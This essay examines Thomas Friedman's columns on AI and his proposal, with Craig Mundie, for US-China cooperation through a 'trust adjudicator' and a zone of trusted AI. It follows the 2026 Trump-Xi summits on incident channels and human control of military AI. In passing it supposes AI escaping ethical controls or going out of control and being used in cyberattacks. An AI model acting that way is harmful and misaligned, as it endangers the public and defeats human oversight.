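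Friedman has other tutors, and flyingpenguin is unfair in coming close to saying that he talks to nobody else. He compared notes with Manyika in 2022. He had also spent time in China studying its AI plans, according to The New York Times's description of the podcast *Tom Friedman's A.I. Nightmare* (2025). But Mundie and Manyika both come from companies that build AI, and Hinton, who is independent of them, was already alarmed. Friedman rarely brings anyone who doubts the premise into his columns, and Mitchell and Newport had to make their objections elsewhere.

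In the Mythos column, Friedman names Microsoft among the companies that would receive the model, then quotes Mundie's advice that such models should go only to "the most responsible governments and companies". He introduces Mundie as a former Microsoft executive, but in October 2024 he had told readers that Mundie still advised the company. If Mundie was still doing so in April 2026, Friedman should have repeated this in the column, because he was recommending an arrangement from which Microsoft stood to benefit.

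### Friedman's answer

Friedman does not seem to have replied to flyingpenguin or Mitchell by name, but he had already addressed part of the criticism. In the September 2025 column where he called Mundie a partner, he also said he had relied heavily on Mundie's thinking. He imagined a reader objecting to his plan ("Friedman, are you crazy?") and said that he and Mundie would love to hear a better idea.

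This clears Friedman of hiding his intellectual debt, but it doesn't answer the complaint about his dependence. The word "partner" strengthens that complaint, because someone who helped form a thesis can't also be the outside expert who tests it. By April 2026 Friedman was introducing the case for working with China with the words "in our view". His invitation was also narrow, since he asked for other ways to govern AI, not for corrections to his account of how it works.

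He has defended his general method more fully. In an interview with Ritula Shah, transcribed by The Singju Post, he called listening the biggest lesson he had learned as a journalist and said he was writing a book about it for an age in which everyone wants to be a columnist. He told Smith that he learns by visiting places where people are inventing the future, such as company research laboratories, and asking what they are working on. He learned to work this way in Beirut during the civil war, where the only data was what people told him.

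A story Friedman tells as a joke against himself shows the risk. As a young agency reporter in Beirut, he had to file the day's temperatures but knew of no weatherman. He would suggest a figure to a colleague named Ahmed, who would agree with it, and the agency would send it out. Listening to people can show what they believe or want, but it is a poor way to find out whether a measurement is right. Friedman had no thermometer to consult in Beirut, but on AI he can consult published tests and researchers who disagree about what they mean.

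Friedman could also say that critics are judging a column by the standards of a textbook. He told Smith that a news story is meant to inform and a column to provoke, and that he is in either "the heating business or the lighting business". That is a fair defence of the hip and the soaring metaphors, but a weaker one of the Mythos column, in which he reported news of private talks and assured readers that the power-grid story was not hyperbole.

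### Attention and error

Whether the attention Friedman brings to AI is worth his mistakes depends on which mistakes readers believe. Someone who believes that AI models spontaneously learned to translate misunderstands how they learn, but could still support sensible rules. The belief that Mythos created a new danger, which Newport heard from frightened readers, does more harm because it implies that withholding Mythos would remove the danger. There is no comparable evidence that Friedman's writing left readers better informed or led any government to act.

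The Decoder reports Mitchell's objection that claims like Friedman's lack scientific evidence. If she is right, every reprint spreads them to more people. Friedman could have avoided such claims without losing readers, which weakens a possible defense, that an accurate article does no good if nobody reads it. Directly below its quotation from his column, NextDraft linked to an explanation by the technology journalist Casey Newton, who was just as worried about Mythos. Newton wrote that the model's hacking skill had come from general improvements that every other laboratory was also pursuing, so criminals might soon have similar models. His warning is as urgent as Friedman's but doesn't depend on superintelligence or on the scenario of a schoolboy switching off the power grid.

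## Whether the United States and China could cooperate as he proposes

Friedman opened his September 2025 column by predicting that AI would drive China and America closer together and that they would "have no choice". He argued that AI will soon be in cars, toasters and pacemakers, and that these products will all collect data about their users. Nobody will want to buy such a product from a country they distrust, so trade will shrink unless Washington and Beijing can assure each other about how the products behave. Friedman told a group of Chinese economists that he had dreamed of the year 2030, when America could sell China only soybeans and buy only soy sauce from it.

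Friedman also argues that the two countries should cooperate because AI will strengthen thieves, hackers and terrorists, and may go out of control by itself. He expects these dangers to destabilize both countries long before they fight each other. He accepts that neither government will want to slow its companies down, because the first country to build superintelligence will gain enormous economic and military advantages. He therefore asks for co-opetition rather than a slowdown.

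Friedman treats distrustful customers and dangerous attackers as one problem, but they call for different remedies. A customer wants to know that a foreign product obeys local law, and a government can demand proof of that on its own, as it does with medicines and cars. Such requirements for sellers won't stop someone planning to attack a hospital, who will use whatever model he can download. To stop him, governments have to control who gets the most dangerous models and repair the software he would attack. Mundie's 2025 plan is much better suited to reassuring customers than to preventing such attacks.

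### A referee in every machine

The first of the plan's three principles is that only AI can regulate AI. Friedman illustrated this by comparing old institutions trying to govern a fleet of autonomous drones to a dog regulating the New York Stock Exchange.

The second principle is the trust adjudicator. It would judge an action first by the country's written laws, whether a person had ordered the action or the machine had chosen it. China and the United States would each keep their own laws. Where no law applied, the adjudicator would apply what Mundie calls "doxa", Greek for common belief, by which he means widely shared principles such as honesty, fairness and respect for human life.

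Third, the two governments would set up working groups on technology, law and diplomacy, and then declare a zone of trusted AI. Any country that wanted to trade or connect with the zone would have to follow the same rules.

The only experiment behind the doxa is Mundie's small test with fables. Friedman finds the method natural because he learned that lying was wrong from the fable of George Washington and the cherry tree. A model may well learn from such stories that honesty is good, but governments mostly disagree about other questions, such as whether the police may read a suspect's messages or what counts as misinformation. Friedman wants the mechanism to prevent "runaway misinformation machines", yet American and Chinese law differ widely on what people may publish, and an adjudicator that applied Chinese law in China would also enforce Chinese censorship.

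The artificial hip from the same column shows how much the adjudicator would have to decide. Suppose a surgeon in Ohio has implanted the Chinese hip. It measures how the patient walks, sends the measurements to the manufacturer and receives new software that adjusts the joint. The adjudicator must first decide whether American law allows the hip to send this patient's data to a server in China. A program could make that decision if lawyers had written a clear enough rule. When new software arrives, the adjudicator must also judge whether it makes a fall more likely. That cannot be determined from statutes or fables, so doctors would have to test the software on patients. If the patient stumbles, the adjudicator has a fraction of a second to decide whether to block a movement, and blocking it may be as dangerous as allowing it.

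The misuse that worries Americans most would happen outside the hip. If the patient were an army officer, the Chinese government might order the manufacturer to hand over the record of her movements. Only an adjudicator in the manufacturer's data center could refuse, and Chinese law might require the company to comply. Friedman wants AI to obey the rules of its host country, regardless of where the company develops or operates it. On that principle American law should prevail, but Beijing would have to let it override Chinese law inside a Chinese data center.

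Someone would also have to check the adjudicator. If the manufacturer installs it, the patient still has to trust the manufacturer. American inspectors could read the code, but the hip's algorithm is a trade secret, and the company's next update could replace the code they had approved. Another AI system could watch the updates, as Mundie's first principle suggests, but both countries would then have to trust that system. They would probably need a laboratory that both accepted, with access to code and servers on each side. Friedman proposes a technical working group but does not say who would inspect what. The newsletter Nonzero, which also calls for the two countries to agree on stringent safeguards, adds that governments must be open enough to demonstrate that they are complying. Demonstrating compliance is the hardest part of any such agreement, and Friedman's plan mostly leaves it out.

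### Borrowing from nuclear arms control

Friedman explains clearly why AI is not like nuclear weapons. A few governments owned the weapons, so the two largest could agree on limits and try to stop the weapons from spreading. Private companies build AI. They answer to shareholders and customers, and some publish their models for anyone to use. Friedman asks readers to imagine a world in which everyone has a "nuclear bazooka" that keeps getting more accurate. Yet Mundie wants an "arms control regime", with working groups modelled on the missile talks Washington and Moscow once held.

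This complicates the plan but doesn't rule it out, because governments regulate banks and airlines without owning them. It means that after reaching an agreement, each president would still have to impose it on companies at home, including those that publish their models. Neither could recall a model that people had already copied.

By May 2026, Friedman had partly solved this. In his New York Times column before the Beijing summit, he wanted the companies to work with the two governments, because neither group could solve the problem alone. Mundie also explained better where the nuclear comparison fails. He said the United States and China had long hidden malicious software in each other's networks, but each knew that if it turned off the other's lights, the other could do the same. "Two guys in a cave with a laptop" have no power grid to lose, so nobody can deter them that way.

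This is a stronger case for cooperation than the one about hips and toasters, because it only requires Americans and Chinese to fear the same attackers, not to agree on what is right or buy each other's products. *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* (Yang, 2026) makes a comparison that may fit this case better than arms control. A disease can spread without any government deciding to release it, and a country that hears early about an outbreak abroad can protect itself even if it dislikes the country that reported it.

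Friedman has an imaginary reader ask whether he is crazy to propose the larger plan. The reader points out that Democrats and Republicans compete to denounce Beijing, that China openly wants to dominate advanced manufacturing, and that America has to reach superintelligence first. Friedman replies that the hawks in both capitals are "the delusional ones", because AI will be part of everything and trade in it will depend on trust. He also cites Mundie, who takes part in a dialogue between American and Chinese experts and often senses that the Chinese worry far more about AI's dangers than many people in American industry and government do.

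Friedman says the plan may be impossible, either because the machines are already clever enough to escape ethical controls or because Americans are too divided from one another and from the rest of the world. Neither reason concerns whether Beijing would keep its side of the agreement, which most sceptics would ask first.

### Why cooperate with a rival?

Flyingpenguin makes the most direct objection to Friedman's proposal. According to its post, in the same week that he called for cooperation with China over Claude Mythos Preview, the United States was restricting chip exports to stop China from developing the abilities he wanted the two countries to work on together. The post calls this a "dumb contradiction" that Friedman failed to notice.

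The charge is partly unfair. Friedman asked the two countries to control who gets powerful models and to defend themselves against attackers, not to build such models together, and co-opetition explicitly allows them to compete over everything else. During the Cold War, the United States kept advanced computers from the Soviet Union while negotiating limits on missiles. But the chip controls make his plan harder to carry out. A shared adjudicator would require Chinese companies to show Americans how their systems work, which they have little reason to do while Washington can use what it learns to tighten the controls.

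Some American conservatives would rather keep pressuring China. Before the September 2026 summit, the Heritage Foundation's *Xi Comes to Washington* (2026) urged Trump to preserve American leverage over technology, Taiwan and Iran instead of trading it for short-term calm. This was general advice, not a reply to Friedman. Four days after the summit ended, the Washington Examiner published Harsanyi's *China is not our peer* (2026) and listed Friedman among its topics. The column dismisses the idea of China as an equal as "wishful or misguided thinking", at least while America keeps a free and open economy.

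Friedman's 2025 plan, in which the two countries would write rules for the rest of the world, depends heavily on whether China is a peer. His 2026 plan depends on this much less, because a Chinese model doesn't have to be as good as the best American one to help someone break into a hospital's computers, and only Beijing can order a Chinese company to withhold it.

People who favor talks with China have often asked for less than Friedman did. In *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, published in Time a week before the September summit, Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026) accepted that neither country was ready to slow down but thought the two still had plenty to discuss. In *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, Campbell (2026) also thought a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely but saw an opening for cooperation on its most dangerous risks.

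Friedman had never made a slowdown his condition. His 2025 plan is more ambitious than theirs in another way, since it would put a system that judges every action into every AI product. His narrower request in May 2026, for cooperation against cyberattacks, was much closer to what Campbell thought possible. According to Nonzero, Ross Douthat, a fellow columnist at his newspaper, also sees a need for cooperation. In a question to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic and a hawk on China, Douthat suggested that humanity's survival would probably depend on Washington and Beijing constantly negotiating over AI.

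### From Beijing to Shenzhen

The two governments had taken small steps toward cooperating on AI before Friedman published his plan. Their officials discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, but the talks did not become a regular series. That November, Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons.

Friedman wanted Trump and Xi to agree at their May 2026 summit in Beijing to work together on AI, and warned that "later will be too late". The two leaders spent most of their time on trade. The Maxwell School's *Yingyi Ma Cited in TIME Article on the Trump-Xi Summit and AI* (2026) summarizes a report that described even chip controls as a minor topic. It also quotes Ma, a sociologist at Syracuse University, who saw the start of "an A.I. cold war". CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*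 found that the leaders discussed technology only lightly and that neither government's summary of the meeting explicitly mentioned technological competition.

Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), published in Shanghai ten days after the summit, was more positive, crediting the two leaders with treating AI more pragmatically. Specialists in *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a DigiChina forum at Stanford, were less sure what the newly announced channels for dialogue would achieve.

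By September, AI was near the top of the agenda, as Friedman had wanted, but the invitation met with suspicion in China. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington had asked for the talks because it feared losing its lead, and that the commentators expected more American restrictions. That July, China had formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, most of them in the developing world. Those partnerships are awkward for Friedman's zone of trusted AI, which would need Washington and Beijing to run one group together, because China had started recruiting members for a group of its own.

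The Washington summit of 23 to 25 September nevertheless produced the first results that resemble part of what he proposed. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists an official dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due in November, and a channel for the two governments to communicate about AI incidents. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the summit brought no major breakthroughs, but analysts thought its working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

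An incident channel is useful because it requires little of either government. If an AI system attacked a Chinese bank from an American server, American officials could explain that their government had not ordered the attack, without opening their companies' code to inspection or agreeing on a moral principle. But the channel helps only after something has gone wrong, whereas the adjudicator was supposed to stop the action beforehand.

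The White House also announced that the leaders would say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The Trump administration uses the phrase for AI in general, including existing systems, so the change is less of a victory for Friedman than it sounds. The Chinese ministry's English list still uses "AI".

Friedman had asked the two presidents to act before a crisis, and the summit did not reassure him. Raw Story quotes him warning four days later that Trump's party and the technology executives who had "effectively paid them" to leave the industry alone had better pray that no destructive AI event occurred before the midterm elections.

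The most substantial agreement came on 19 November, when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. This goes well beyond the 2024 understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons, but Bessent's wording leaves its limits unclear. He spoke first of "any military decisions" and then of "major" military actions, and a drone that picks its own target during a battle might fall under the first description but not the second. The report mentions no means of checking whether either army complies.

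Bessent insisted that competition over AI would not affect the agreement. This is an example of co-opetition, and it counts against the view that rivals cannot cooperate on AI while they compete over it. But the agreement relies on human control, whereas Mundie's first principle was that humans are too slow to regulate AI. Both can be right, because a general can approve a major attack but nobody can approve each adjustment of an artificial hip. The governments began with decisions that people can still make themselves and did not address the adjudicator's job.

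Trump and Xi remained far apart on wider rules. Trump, in Shenzhen, rejected global regulation of AI, while Xi called for the two countries to address its security risks together and keep it under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). This contrast fits Mundie's impression that the Chinese are more worried, and it suggests that Washington may be as large an obstacle as Beijing. Xi's call is weaker evidence of what China would accept in practice, because China is behind in advanced chips, by "many years" in Bessent's estimate, and has an obvious interest in rules that would restrain the leader.

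Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centers where Chinese companies rent computing power. The Chinese commentators who had expected tighter controls were right. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) described a brief hug and some hand-holding, but listed AI chips and export controls among the big disputes that remained. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the new restrictions to test the improvement in relations. The two leaders still agreed on military AI, so flyingpenguin's contradiction does not rule out every kind of cooperation. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported that the two sides would draw up an action plan for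 stable relations.

Bessent's reason for wanting to stay ahead is a bigger problem for Friedman's proposal. Friedman wants both governments to see those who use AI in cyberattacks as a common enemy. Bessent also worries about such attacks, but he blames "dangerous" Chinese models and thinks the best defense is for American laboratories to keep their lead.

Trade has so far moved closer to the outcome Friedman fears, in which the two countries trade only goods like soybeans and soy sauce, than to his plan. The two governments have proposed tariff cuts on about $30 billion of imports from each other, but only on goods they consider non-strategic. China would cut tariffs on some American farm products, and the United States mostly on consumer goods. This is still some way from the outcome he fears, and the governments are protecting their technology rather than the safety of patients with hip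 implants, but they found it easiest to agree on products that require the least trust.

Friedman's timetable has slipped. In May 2026 he said there was "no more road" left to kick the problem down, but by November he did not expect both countries to grasp the scale of AI until 2027. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.
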